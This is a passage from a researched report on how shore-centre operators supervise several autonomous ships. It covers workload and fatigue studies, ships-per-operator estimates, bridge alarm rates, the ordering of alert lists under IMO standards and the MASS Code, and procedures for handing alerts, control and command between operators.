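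MARIN's *Immersive A/B testing* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the number of operators rather than the number of ships. Twelve naval professionals operated a simulated frigate accompanied by four uncrewed vessels. One arrangement had six operators in four locations, with an analyst ashore providing technical support, and the other had four operators in two locations. In the preliminary results, the larger team had a lower workload and performed better. Since the team's size, location and specialisation all changed together, the results don't show how much the two extra people contributed. They do suggest that "ships per operator" is a misleading measure when several people with different jobs share the same ships.

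### Quiet watches and busy watches

On a quiet watch, the main danger is that the operator stops noticing things. Automation that works almost all the time gives people little reason to check it. Arholm cites a small 2018 maritime study in which a system failed without setting off an alarm, and all but one of the participants without specific training missed the failure.

Tam, Hopcraft and colleagues (2021), in *The potential mental health effects of remote control*, describe a related problem from research on automated cars. Drivers with too little to do can lose alertness, which is called passive fatigue, and perform worse. Tam and colleagues expect companies to give remote crews several ships, partly to avoid this problem and partly to justify the crews' salaries.

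On a busy watch, by contrast, the operator is alert but the ships have to wait for attention, as the *Alder*, the *Birch* and the *Cedar* did. Cheng and colleagues list giving a command to the wrong ship among the errors identified in earlier research, a mistake that an officer on a conventional bridge can hardly make. Tam and colleagues also worry about longer-term strain, because automation takes over the easy parts of each voyage and the remote operator may go from one ship's difficult moment to another's without calm stretches in between.

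Adding a ship could therefore make a quiet watch safer but a busy one more dangerous. In Arholm's study, the group with three ships reacted fastest on average. This fits the idea that supervising one ship is too dull, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators suitable activities to keep them alert. That seems a better remedy than another ship, because operators can stop an activity when the watch gets busy but would still have to supervise the extra ship.

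Time of day matters too. The third relevant ESREL paper, *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2023), reports a study of six male postgraduate navigation students. Each controlled one simulated container ship near Shenzhen for four hours in the morning and, on another day, four hours in the evening.

The evening watch was more tiring than the morning watch. Average sleepiness on a nine-point scale was 4.7 in the evening and 2.9 in the morning. Workload ratings were also higher in the evening, at 44 compared with 36. Reactions to a sound took 536 milliseconds instead of 475, and reactions that required a choice were also slower, but simple visual reactions did not differ significantly. These delays hardly matter on a ship, but they suggest reduced alertness.

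In Li and colleagues' simulator study, sleepiness rose for about an hour and a half in the daytime and two hours in the evening, then levelled off. Most of the experiments on several ships used sessions of 30 minutes or less, so they ended while operators were still relatively fresh. Li and colleagues probably understated the problem. Their "night" watch ended at 11 pm, well before the hours when people find it hardest to stay awake, and every 25 minutes the students left the simulator for short tests in another room, a break that an operator on a real midnight-to-four watch does not get. No student supervised more than one ship, so how fatigue combines with a larger fleet remains untested.

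### An estimate from robotics

Robotics researchers have a simple way of estimating how many machines one person can run, which they call fan-out. Applied to ships, it is:

**ships per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

One estimate of how many ships an operator can supervise is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a ship can safely go without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before leaving it. The added one is the ship the operator is dealing with while the others run unattended.

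Suppose each ship needs ten minutes of attention and can then sail alone for 50, as in one version of the six-ship plan. The formula gives 50 ÷ 10 + 1, or six ships, which keeps the operator busy for the whole watch. In Arholm's version, each ship needs five minutes and can sail alone for 55, so the formula would allow twelve. Six ships therefore take either all of the operator's time or half of it, depending on how much attention each ship is assumed to need, which nobody seems to have tested.

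The formula is useful for showing what must improve before one operator can supervise more ships. Better automation lengthens the neglect time, and better displays shorten the interaction time. But the formula has serious weaknesses as a staffing rule.

The estimate leaves out the time it takes to switch between ships. If the operator needs two minutes to rebuild a picture of each ship, interaction time rises from ten minutes to twelve and the limit falls from six ships to 5.2, or five in practice. Neglect time, how long a ship can be left alone, also shrinks in traffic or bad weather, just when each ship needs more attention. If a ship can be left for only ten minutes and still needs ten minutes of work, the limit drops from six ships to two, and the operator would have to hand off four ships in those conditions.

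The formula also assumes that the ships need attention one at a time. If an emergency lasts one minute and sets off no alert, an operator who checks each of six ships for ten minutes once an hour has about an 18% chance of looking at the right ship during that minute. Shorter, more frequent checks would improve the odds but require more switching between ships. An operator supervising six ships therefore depends on alerts to know where to look.

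### How often two ships need attention at once

Suppose each of three ships needs the operator's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none needs attention at a given moment is 0.95³, or 85.7%, and the chance that exactly one does is 3 × 0.05 × 0.95², or 13.5%. Two or three ships therefore need attention at the same time about 0.7% of the time.

A centre operates all 168 hours of the week, so an overlap of 0.7% amounts to 1.2 hours a week. With six ships the share is 3.3%, or 5.5 hours a week. The table shows the weekly hours of overlap for other fleet sizes, and for ships that need attention twice as often.

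| Ships | Each needs attention 5% of the time | Each needs attention 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 3 | 1.2 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 4 | 2.4 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 6 | 5.5 hours | 19.2 hours |
| 10 | 14.5 hours | 44.3 hours |

Doubling the fleet from three ships to six multiplies the overlap by four and a half, because overlaps depend on pairs of ships, and the number of pairs rises from three to fifteen. Doubling the attention each ship needs has nearly as large an effect. A company that wants its operators to cover more ships should therefore probably start by reducing the attention each ship needs.

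If each demand lasts ten minutes, 1.2 hours of overlap a week amounts to about fifteen periods of five minutes each, or two a day. With six ships there would be around ten a day. Most would be harmless, such as a routine call from one ship while another passes a ferry, but ten a day is too many to treat as exceptional.

Two operators can cover six ships better by sharing them than by taking three each. If each has three ships, one or the other has two or more ships needing attention at once for about 2.4 hours a week. If either operator can take any of the six, they run short only when three or more ships need attention at once, which happens for about 22 minutes a week. This is the best argument for the pool of operators that Seafar uses on inland waterways. As with a backup operator, sharing works only if both operators already know all six ships well enough to step in.

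These results assume that each ship needs attention 5% of the time. MEGURI's autonomous system was in use for more than 97% of its long test voyage, so 5% is not absurd. But a ship can need attention while its autonomous system is running, and a coastal ship that docks twice a day will need far more attention than one crossing an ocean. The calculation also assumes that demands are independent, but a storm or a failure at the centre can affect the whole fleet at once. Real overlaps are therefore likely to be more frequent and more serious than the table suggests.

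### Why no fixed ratio follows

The experiments suggest that three ships usually demand more of an operator than one, and that the difference can be decisive when time is short and the operator gets no warning. The experiments were too small to justify a legal maximum of three or six ships.

Even if all 32 people in the Trondheim experiment had taken control in time, once each, the true failure rate could plausibly have been as high as 9%, which no shipping company or regulator would accept. Measuring rare failures takes hundreds or thousands of trials, or long records from working centres. Participants in a simulator also know that the researchers have probably planned something, while a real operator may wait months for an emergency and may have stopped expecting one by then.

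There is little other maritime research to draw on. Saghafian and colleagues reviewed human-factors research across several industries. After screening, they kept 223 articles from 2013 to 2023, 15 of which were maritime.

The MASS Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. An inspector could check a fixed limit by counting, and a company under commercial pressure could not argue for an exception. But supervising three ferries in a busy canal is a different job from supervising three cargo ships in mid-ocean. A limit suited to the ocean would be dangerous in the canal, and lowering it to make the canal safe would leave operators of ocean ships underused.

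Massterly moved from one ship to two and then to a trial with three over about seven months, which is more sensible than picking a number in advance. Workboat365 reports that the project found much of the work was changing procedures and building trust between the crews and the people ashore. A centre that has done this with three ships has learned more about those ships and their crews than about the next three it might supervise.

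The Japanese programme is considering limits that change with the conditions. Kondo's *想定する自動運航船の前提条件* ("Assumed Preconditions for Autonomous Ships"), another presentation from the MEGURI project, assumes that operators work in pairs. One monitors the ships and helps with steering, and the other decides when to avoid traffic and carries out the manoeuvre. A pair watching one ship can work within that ship's normal limits on traffic and sea area, but some of the limits tighten when the pair watches two. With three or four, most of the ships in Kondo's example must be in open sea with no other vessel within a set distance.

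If one ship then needs steering from shore, the pair stays with it and another pair immediately takes over the rest. These are planning assumptions, and the project has not shown that they are safe. They at least tie the number of ships to what is happening around those ships, which fits Murai's finding that the captain's gaze followed the congestion. Kondo's table still gives no value for the distance to the nearest vessel.

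## How are alerts from several ships sorted and shown?

The layout of the alert list affects which ship an operator looks at first. The MASS Code bases its alert rules on IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010), which was written for the bridge of a single ship.

### Alerts on an ordinary bridge

An alert announces an abnormal condition that needs attention. Radar, electronic charts, steering gear, fire detectors and engines all produce them, and IMO wanted one scheme for the whole bridge. The work drew on field studies aboard ships and a correspondence group coordinated by Germany, according to *Development of a Concept for Bridge Alert Management*. The resulting standard has four priorities:

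| Priority | Condition | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life, or to the ship and its machinery | Set out in a separate IMO code |
| Alarm | Needs immediate attention and action | Continuing sound and flashing message |
| Warning | Needs immediate attention but no immediate action; could become hazardous | Brief sound and flashing message |
| Caution | Out of the ordinary, but below a warning | Steady message, nothing to acknowledge |

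An officer who acknowledges an alarm or warning confirms having seen it. The message then stops flashing but stays on the screen until the condition ends. Silencing an alarm stops only the noise, which normally starts again after 30 seconds if nobody has acknowledged the alarm. An unacknowledged warning must repeat or become an alarm within five minutes.

The standard also sorts alerts into three categories according to where an officer can deal with them. Category A alerts warn of dangers such as collision and grounding. An officer can judge these dangers only by looking at the radar or chart, so the alerts sound only at that equipment. An officer can understand and acknowledge a category B alert from a central display. Category C alerts, including some engine alerts, appear on the bridge, but somebody has to acknowledge them elsewhere, such as in the engine room.

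The central display brings all the alerts together. It should have room for at least 20 recent ones, with the highest priority first and, within each priority, in the order they occurred. Officers can silence all the alerts with one key press, but they have to acknowledge alarms and warnings one at a time, presumably so that nobody can clear the list without reading it. Alerts that have ended move to a history list.

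All this assumes a single ship with its crew nearby. IMO refers throughout to the "bridge team", and only one central alert system may be active on a bridge at a time. Priorities are based on danger to "the ship", which needs no further identification when there is only one. Alarms sound different from warnings, but alarms from different ships, such as the *Alder* and the *Birch*, need not sound different from each other.

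The rule for lost connections depends even more on people being close by. If the central display loses contact with the radar, it should show one warning and remove the radar's alerts from the active list. This is safe on a bridge because the radar still sounds its own alarms a few metres away. If a remote operations centre copied the rule and a ship's data link failed, a single warning would replace all of that ship's alerts on the screen. The Code adopts only the "basic principles" of the 2010 standard, so designers are free to improve on this rule, for example by keeping the ship's last known alerts on the screen and marking them as out of date.

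### What the MASS Code adds

Several of the Code's principles come almost word for word from the bridge standard. One is that a single situation should raise no more than one alert, "if practicable" (II/13.3.2). If a generator fails and stops three pumps, the operator should ideally get one alert about the generator instead of four separate alerts. Each alert should also give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do (II/13.3.3), and the system should keep the number of alerts down, especially high-priority ones (II/13.3.5).

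Other provisions adapt the standard to people working in different places. An audible alert should lead the operator to the task station or display for the function that raised it, so a collision alarm should sound where someone can act to avoid the collision (II/13.3.6). Alerts should look and behave the same at every task station as far as practicable, and an operator's response to an alert at one station should be visible at the others concerned (II/13.3.7). This helps when a navigator and an engineer ashore both see the same fault, but it helps less when one station serves three ships, because a sound that leads the operator to the right screen does not identify the ship. The 2010 standard allows spoken alerts, so starting each one with the ship's name would be a simple remedy.

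IMO also lists examples of alerts that conventional ships do not need (II/13.4.1):

- The ship enters a fallback state, or its systems recognise that it needs to.
- The ship has left its operational envelope and cannot enter a fallback state.
- Equipment fails in a way that affects the ship's functions or makes operation much riskier, for example by removing a backup.
- A critical system is outside its design limits or about to exceed them.
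- Something fails in the centre itself, such as the power supply, a task station, software or communications.

The list does not assign priorities to these alerts. A ship that cannot reach a fallback state would surely rate at least an alarm, but two suppliers could reasonably rank the loss of a backup differently. This matters little while each ship has its own screen. Once alerts from several ships appear in one list, the *Alder*'s supplier may call a fault a warning while the *Birch*'s supplier calls the same fault an alarm, and the *Birch*'s alert will go to the top even though its fault is no more serious.

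Under II/13.2.2, alert management should be optimised with the concept of operations in mind. The concept of operations describes one ship, so the optimised systems of three ships can still together produce too many alerts for one person watching all three.

Under II/13.4.2 of the Code, task stations that present alerts for several ships should have "the means to organize alerts per MASS" and the means to delegate a ship's alerts to another station. A designer could meet the first part of this provision merely by showing one list for the whole fleet and adding a button that filters it by ship.

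### Two ships on one screen

Suppose one operator monitors the *Alder* and the *Birch* on one display. The *Alder* has two generators, either of which can power the ship. At 02:11 one stops. The ship sails on normally but has no backup generator. Two minutes later the *Birch* raises an alert for a dangerous target, a vessel that will pass much too close in eleven minutes. Both ships also have minor alerts on the list.

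The collision danger is an alarm under the 2010 criteria, and the lost generator is probably a warning. The same five alerts could appear in either of these orders:

| Line | Grouped by ship | Ranked across both ships |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Alder*, warning, 02:11: generator 2 stopped | *Birch*, alarm, 02:13: dangerous target |
| 2 | *Alder*, caution, 02:12: generator 1 heavily loaded | *Birch*, warning, 02:09: wind near limit |
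| 3 | *Birch*, alarm, 02:13: dangerous target | *Alder*, warning, 02:11: generator 2 stopped |
| 4 | *Birch*, warning, 02:09: wind near limit | *Birch*, caution, 02:10: camera obscured |
| 5 | *Birch*, caution, 02:10: camera obscured | *Alder*, caution, 02:12: generator 1 heavily loaded |

The grouped list puts the most urgent alert on the third line because *Alder* comes before *Birch* in the alphabet. With six ships and longer lists, the *Birch*'s alarm could be off the bottom of the screen or inside a collapsed panel. An operator already working through the *Alder*'s electrical fault might hear the alarm and assume it came from the *Alder*.

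The ranked list correctly puts the *Birch* first, but it separates the two entries about the *Alder*'s generators. Together, they show that one generator is powering the whole ship and is close to its limit. If it fails too, the *Alder* will drift with nobody on board to restart a generator. If the ship is due to enter a narrow channel in 20 minutes, the operator needs to slow it down or keep it outside before then. Neither entry is an alarm, so both stay low on the list while the operator deals with the *Birch*.

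A ranked list also hides differences in how much time is left. Suppose the *Alder* had raised its own collision alarm at 02:08, with 25 minutes left. It would come above the *Birch*'s alarm in a list ordered by time of occurrence, even though the *Birch* has only 11 minutes. The ships' alarm settings may also differ. If one master wants an alarm for anything passing within a mile and another for anything within a quarter of a mile, the two alarms have the same rank but signal quite different dangers.

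Operators probably need both a view across all the ships and a view of each one. A strip across the top could show the most urgent alert from each ship, with the time left to act, above a separate list for each ship. Operators would use the strip to decide which ship to attend to next, then check that ship's list to see what was wrong. This is a design judgement, as nobody appears to have tested these layouts against each other with operators supervising several ships.

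### How many alarms ships produce

Any of these layouts works with five alerts, but real ships produce far more. Schliemann-Haug (2024), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, investigated the problem for the classification society Lloyd's Register. The research team visited 15 ships run by ten companies and collected questionnaires from 65 watchkeepers, 60 of them through interviews. It chose ships with good safety records, reasoning that problems found there would probably exist on worse ships too.

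To measure alarms on the bridge, observers with pen and paper recorded every one they heard on two nearly new passenger ships of the same design. Both ships complied with the 2010 standard. The observers made three recordings, all in calm weather:

| Voyage | Duration | Bridge alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minorca to Mallorca | 15 hours 49 minutes | 352 |
| La Palma to Tenerife | 15 hours 42 minutes | 105 |
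| Strait of Gibraltar, at night | 2 hours 41 minutes | 163 |

These counts include what IMO would call warnings, because the officers did not distinguish warnings from alarms. During the busiest hour in the strait there were 74 alarms. The officers guessed that they had heard 50 to 70 over the whole passage, less than half the true number. They had largely stopped relying on the alarms and were navigating by looking out of the window, while a quartermaster went round muting them.

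The first two voyages were similar in length, but one produced more than three times as many alarms as the other. The ports, traffic and settings all differed. The first ship followed company policy for its radar and electronic chart settings, while the captain of the second had chosen more relaxed ones. So at least part of the alarm load depends on the settings, and a shared centre will have to decide who chooses them for each ship.

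Over the first two voyages, the bridge received an average of 9.5 alarms an hour in open sea, 18.3 near the coast and 27.9 in confined waters. A 2004 investigation of three passenger ships had found rates of 3.2, 10.8 and 26.2. The samples are too small and too different to prove that the standard increased the number of alarms, but nothing in them suggests that it reduced the number.

Many of the alarms were of little use. About 61% of the bridge officers said at least 40% of alarms repeated one they had seen in the previous five minutes. Among engineers, 58% said they often or sometimes received two or more alarms meaning the same thing. The 2010 standard already included the principle of one alert per situation, so repeating it in the MASS Code will achieve little unless somebody checks the result.

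Alarm priorities did not help much either. One watchkeeper said, "There (is) only one priority." Guidance for process plants, such as refineries, recommends that roughly 80% of alarms be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that the serious ones stand out. If most alarms have the same priority, sorting them by priority across a fleet produces little more than a chronological list.

Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025) followed this up with engine-room data in a conference paper, also called *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*. They analysed more than 40 million logged events from 11 of the ships. The process-industry standard recommends no more than ten alarms in any ten-minute period. In their worst ten minutes, a product tanker had 21 alarms, a chemical tanker had 79, a cargo ship for wheeled vehicles had 282 and a cruise ship had 4,691.

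Watchkeepers also said that only 29% of their ten most typical alarms required any action. Some coped by silencing alarms without acknowledging them, because on their engine-room systems this stopped an alarm from sounding again if the fault returned. Observers noted 42 alarms during one cruise ship's departure, and a watchkeeper silenced 34 of them as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical, according to Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025). The system recorded 106 alarms over the same period.

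These figures do not apply directly to uncrewed cargo ships. Five of the 15 ships were cruise ships, where spa pools also set off engine-room alarms, and none were container ships or bulk carriers. On one chemical tanker, the researchers noticed three engine-room alarms in eight hours that included a departure and an arrival. An uncrewed cargo ship will not have spa-pool alarms, but it may need extra sensors to detect faults that a crew would have seen, heard or smelled.

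### Adding up the alarms of several ships

Under the process-industry standard, 12 alarms an hour is the most that is likely to be acceptable for one operator. The figures in the table are the average bridge alarm rates multiplied by the number of ships, on the assumption that every alarm reaches the same person.

| Where the ships are | One ship | Three ships | Six ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 9.5 an hour | 28.5 an hour | 57 an hour |
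| Near the coast | 18.3 an hour | 54.9 an hour | 109.8 an hour |
| Confined waters | 27.9 an hour | 83.7 an hour | 167.4 an hour |

By this measure, one such ship in open sea is acceptable but two are too many. Three ships near the coast would produce almost one alarm a minute. An operator with three ships would stay within the limit only if the ships averaged no more than four alarms an hour each. The quiet chemical tanker would be well below that rate, at least for engine-room alarms.

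The same number of alarms is also harder to handle when they come from several ships, because the operator loses time switching between them. The officers in the Strait of Gibraltar could abandon their alarm system because they had a window and only one ship to look after. A remote operator who gives up on the alarms still has cameras, but cannot watch those of every ship at once. Distrust may also spread between ships. An operator who dismisses forty false alarms from the *Alder* in a night may be slower to believe the first alarm from the *Birch*. That is a guess, but research in other industries has found that people respond more slowly and put in less effort when they expect alarms to be false.

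Alarms can also mislead when they clear quickly. On the day the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost power in a storm off Norway in March 2019, its generators set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil between five and nine in the morning. The engine crew acknowledged each one, and it cleared within seconds (Porathe, 2023, *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*). That afternoon the generators shut down automatically, and the ship drifted towards the rocks before the crew restarted them. An operator supervising several ships could easily miss such a pattern, because each alarm leaves the active list as soon as the oil level recovers. A count of repeated alarms beside each ship's name would make the pattern easier to notice.

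The blackout itself then set off about 1,000 alarms in ten seconds. In a list ranked across a fleet, a flood like that from the *Alder* could bury a single collision alarm from the *Birch*. This is the best argument for separate lists: the *Alder*'s alarms would fill the *Alder*'s list and leave the *Birch*'s readable. Only one of the 15 ships in the 2024 study had a system that suppressed the less important alarms during a blackout, and its engineers found it immensely helpful. (A condition that affects several ships at once has its own rule in the Code.)

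Companies can reduce the everyday alarm load without new technology. In the engine-room data, the ten most frequent alarms made up an average of 39% of a ship's total. In a pilot on a cruise ship, a researcher and the crew spent a week on the ten worst alarms and dealt with six, which had caused about 21% of the alarms over the previous six months. The owner later fixed the other four, which had caused another 27%. Two of the ten came from valves fitted the wrong way round. Repairs like these would be a sensible condition for adding a ship to a shared centre, since every remaining nuisance alarm takes operators' attention from the other ships.

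Schliemann-Haug presented the findings to delegates at IMO's subcommittee on ship design and construction in January 2026, according to The Mission to Seafarers' *Lloyd's Register brings alarm management strategies to the IMO*. The MASS Code, which followed four months later, sets no numerical limit on alarms for one ship or several.

### A screen that explains the alarm

A sorted list only shows the operator which ship to look at. Thomas Porathe, a design researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology who worked on the MUNIN project, has proposed a screen for the next step. Porathe first described it in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021) as a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display". It opens automatically when a ship raises an alarm and is meant to show the situation at a glance, show how the automation interprets it and plans to respond, and give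 the operator a simple way to intervene.

Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, sketched the screen in more detail. In one example, another vessel approaches from the port side and should give way under the collision regulations, but has not. An icon shows the type of vessel and the angle from which someone on the bridge would see it. Other symbols give the visibility, wind and current, and a chart shows both ships. A short text explains which rule applies and what the automation intends to do. The border is yellow for information, orange for a warning and red for an alarm.

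A clock counts down the 36 seconds until the automation turns the ship. The operator can order the turn at once or choose a different action. If the operator does nothing, or the data link fails, the ship turns anyway. Porathe insists on this because an operator who has been busy with another ship may need minutes to catch up, and the automation should never simply hand over control.

The countdown shows the time left to act, which the alert list in the 2010 standard does not. If each ship had its own countdown, a centre could sort alarms of equal priority by deadline instead of by start time. However, the sketch shows only one ship's problem on one large screen. If the *Alder* and the *Birch* both raise alarms, the second screen could open over the first and hide a countdown that is still running.

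The idea also depends on the automation detecting and diagnosing problems correctly. Porathe acknowledges that the screen will not open if the system fails to detect a problem, and that a wrong diagnosis will waste the operator's time with irrelevant information. A clear, confidently worded explanation could make a wrong diagnosis harder to question, which is a good reason to show the camera or radar picture beside the explanation.

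No test of the display appears to have been published. The 2021 paper was desk research, as the pandemic prevented interviews and focus groups. The 2022 paper includes a plan to test the display in future studies, and the 2023 paper reproduces the sketch but reports no tests. The closest evidence is the Trondheim ferry experiment, in which warnings helped most when operators were watching three ferries. This is encouraging for alerts in general, but participants faced only one emergency at a time, so the experiment cannot show whether Porathe's display would help an operator handle two at once.

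## How are alerts, control and command handed to someone else?

When two ships raise alarms at once, an operator can deal with them in turn or hand one ship to a colleague. A handover can mean that the colleague takes over the ship's alerts, its controls or the whole watch, or that the ship gets a new master. Any of these can happen without the others, so two people can agree that a colleague "has the *Birch*" and mean different things.

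| What moves | What stays where it was | Who needs to know | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert handling: acknowledging, silencing and following up one ship's alerts | Command, and also control and the watch unless someone hands them over too | Both operators, the master and anyone else working on that ship | II/13.4.2 |
| Control: the ability to operate the ship or some of its functions | Command | The old and new control positions and anyone on board | III/18.2.5 |
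| The watch: responsibility for watching over the ship for a set period | Command | Both operators, the master and whoever has the controls | II/14.2.2.3 |
| Command: the master's responsibility for the ship | Control and the watch, which the same operators can keep | Both masters, the ship's operators, anyone on board and the company | II/14.2.1.15 |

The column on who needs to know is partly inferred, because the Code does not list who should be told about a new watch or a new master. It does provide for a display of where control is held and for showing alert actions at the other stations concerned.

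### Delegating a ship's alerts

IMO devotes half a sentence to delegation, which covers alert handling "for selected MASS to another task station" (II/13.4.2). In practice this would probably take four steps:

1. The operator selects a whole ship, such as the *Birch*, rather than individual alerts.
2. The operator chooses another task station. Its user should already know the ship, since II/14.4.2 expects operators to familiarise themselves with each ship they are assigned to.
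3. The *Birch*'s alerts start sounding at the new station, and the buttons for acknowledging and silencing them work there. The old station may go on showing the alerts for information.
4. The other stations concerned with the *Birch* show that its alerts have moved, and later show what the new operator does about them.

The wording of II/13.4.2 sends the alerts to a task station, which may have nobody sitting at it.

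Operators should be able to acknowledge or silence an alert only at a station used by whoever is in charge of the related task (II/13.3.8). Delegating the alerts alone is therefore rarely enough. If the *Birch*'s collision alarms go to a colleague, the colleague should also be in charge of avoiding collisions for the *Birch* and needs a station with the controls to do so, so that whoever silences the alarm can also turn the ship.

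Each ship's master should also receive alerts and have access to alert management "at all times" (II/13.3.9). This is hard to reconcile with II/13.3.8, which seems meant to prevent two people from handling the same alert. If access includes acknowledging alerts, that could happen. If it covers only viewing, the master may see an alarm go unanswered and be unable to respond, although II/8.7.3 gives the master the means to intervene. A reasonable compromise would let the master view all alerts but acknowledge one only after taking over the task it concerns.

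"At all times" also needs some interpretation on the *Cedar*, because the master has to sleep. The ship would probably satisfy the provision if it sounded alarms in the master's cabin but only listed cautions, such as one for an obscured camera.

The Code has no rule on whether the receiving operator must accept the ship, how long an offer to hand it over can stay open or how control is returned. The nearest safeguards apply to single alerts. The 2010 bridge standard requires an unanswered alarm to sound again, and an unacknowledged fire alarm should set off a second alarm at the control stations and throughout the ship (III/20.2.4). The fire rule is the better model because it alerts more people, while repeating an alarm doesn't help if nobody is at the desk.

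Companies would have to add the rest. A workable procedure might have these rules:

- The sender keeps the ship's alerts, including their sound, until a named person accepts them.
- If nobody accepts within a set time, perhaps 60 seconds, the offer goes to the manager on duty.
- The sender passes on the open alerts, recent actions and any promises made to the master or to other ships.
- The receiver can refuse.
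- Taking a ship back requires the same briefing and acceptance as giving it away.
- A log records who had which ship, and when.

Operational procedures belong in the safety management systems of the ship and the centre (II/5.7.3). But if three companies own the three ships, each could write its own delegation rule, and operators would then use the same button under three different rules. The centre's joint watch plan covers all the ships (II/5.9.4), so it seems a better place for a common rule.

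### Two ships passed on to steer a third

In the earlier night watch example, an operator named Hansen is supervising the *Alder*, the *Birch* and the *Cedar*. At 02:14 Hansen decides to steer the *Alder* past the fishing boats by hand and delegates the other two ships to the task station of a colleague, Vik, who has just gone next door to take a call.

Suppose the centre's system has no acceptance step. Hansen's station stops sounding alarms for the *Birch* and the *Cedar*, so the handover appears to have succeeded. At 02:16 the wind passes the *Birch*'s limit and an alarm sounds at Vik's empty desk. When Vik returns at 02:20, nobody has been looking after either ship for six minutes, and the *Birch* has needed help for the last four.

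With an acceptance step and a 60-second limit, the offer would have gone to the manager at 02:15, who could have fetched Vik or taken the ships. Until then, Hansen's station would have kept sounding alerts for all three ships, which would have been distracting at a bad moment but safer than silence. With a shorter limit, the manager would be interrupted by offers that Vik was about to accept. Hansen would do better to delegate a few minutes earlier, while the *Alder* can still wait.

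Vik accepts both ships at 02:20. A minute later a cooling-water alarm sounds for the *Cedar*, both at Vik's station and in the master's cabin. The master wakes and acknowledges it, which silences the alarm and stops it flashing on Vik's screen. Vik sees the acknowledgement and assumes that the people on board are dealing with the problem, while the master assumes that the centre is, since it normally handles engine alarms at night. Neither of them acts, and the engine continues to overheat.

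The system in this example did what II/13.3.7 provides for, because Vik could see that someone had acted. But an acknowledgement shows only that someone has seen the alert, not that they are dealing with it. A shared centre therefore probably needs a separate entry for "I am dealing with this", with a name beside it. Until the master makes that entry, the alarm would remain Vik's job.

By 02:45 the *Alder* is clear of the fishing boats and Hansen wants to take back control of the other ships. Vik has turned the *Birch* into the wind at its master's request, and has agreed with the *Cedar*'s master to run its engine at reduced power until the crew have checked a pump. Neither agreement appears in the alert list. If Hansen takes back control without knowing about them, the *Birch* might return to its planned route and the *Cedar* to full speed.

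Hansen's knowledge of both ships is now half an hour old. The return therefore needs as much care as the original handover, though it will seem to need less because Hansen had the ships before. Taking them back one at a time would help. If the watch ends at four, it may be better to leave both ships with Vik.

### Which ship to give away

Hansen kept the difficult ship and handed over the easier ones, whereas the MUNIN project planned for operators to hand over the difficult ship. The diploma thesis *Autonomous ships and the operator's role in a Shore Control Centre* (Barthelsson and Sagefjord, 2017) describes the project's "situation room". When a ship's situation became too complex for one operator, a full bridge team would take over that ship and run it from this room, much as on a conventional bridge. AAWA, a later project, also discussed a situation room but did not prioritise it, and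 expected operators to carry more responsibility for a few ships each.

When an operator keeps the difficult ship, the person who has followed the problem goes on handling it, and a colleague takes the other ships, which can probably wait for a proper briefing. The Nordic centre with a backup operator also works this way. When the difficult ship goes to a situation room instead, more people can work on it and they have no other duties, but they start out knowing less about it than the operator who called them.

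Passing two ships to a colleague and taking them back also involves more handovers (four) than sending one ship to the situation room and taking it back (two). If each handover independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is 3.9% with four handovers and 2.0% with two. A centre that delegated two ships twice a night would make 2,920 handovers a year, and about 29 would go wrong at that rate. The 1% is only an assumption, but the example shows why a centre should not treat delegation as a risk-free way to balance the work.

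Handing the ship to the situation room looks attractive to me when there are minutes to spare, but the operator already steering should keep it if only seconds remain. A rule could therefore depend on the time left.

In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), a fleet manager looks after the fleet and passes individual problems to a remote operator. The operator deals with only one vehicle at a time, so never has to hand over other vehicles first. A shipping centre could do the same, but it would have to pay for operators who spend much of a quiet night waiting.

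### Moving the controls

Two people acknowledging the same alarm may cause confusion. Two people steering the same ship can cause a collision within minutes. If Hansen orders the *Alder* to starboard while someone at another station orders it to port, the ship might follow whichever command arrives last. IMO lists five conditions for a safe transfer (III/18.2.5):

- The stations, centres and ship can transfer and synchronise all the necessary information.
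- Transfer still works during a failure, a recovery or an emergency at the centre or control station.
- Nobody can exercise control from more than one location at the same time.
- Both the centre and the ship clearly indicate the present control location.
- The transfer causes no loss of control.

Handing over control is difficult because the ship has no controller for a moment if the old station releases control before the new one takes it, and two controllers if the new one takes it first. One solution is for the ship's own computer to record a single controlling station. The computer would keep accepting commands from Hansen's station until Vik's was connected and up to date, then switch to Vik's in one step and send both stations a confirmation.

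The screens should also use the ship's record to show which station has control. Suppose the ship switches to Vik's station but a poor data link loses the confirmation. Vik's screen still shows Hansen in control, Hansen has already given up control, and neither touches the controls. If the screens marked the information as out of date, one of the operators would at least have a reason to check.

An indicator on board is useful even when the ship is unmanned, because technicians and pilots come aboard. A technician servicing a winch needs to know whether someone ashore can start it. The Code separately provides for measures to prevent remote or autonomous activation of machinery while authorised people on board are operating or servicing it (III/24.2.7).

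Taken literally, the ban on control from several locations would rule out arrangements that already work. On Massterly's cargo ships, the people on the bridge steer while an engineer ashore can control the machinery. The ban makes more sense if it applies to each function separately. Other parts of the Code support this reading. The record attached to a ship's safety certificate lists where each function is located, and operators should know which systems they can control and where control is being exercised from (III/18.2.4). On such a ship, a screen showing only "control: ashore" would be too vague because it would not identify which functions are controlled from there.

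Unlike an ordinary transfer, an override does not involve two people who agree. It should be simple, independent of the system it controls and able to give control immediately (III/16.5). If an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control "until the emergency is over" (II/13.4.3). The Code does not specify who decides that the emergency is over, so a procedure should. Otherwise, the ship may stay with the emergency team because nobody thinks to hand it back.

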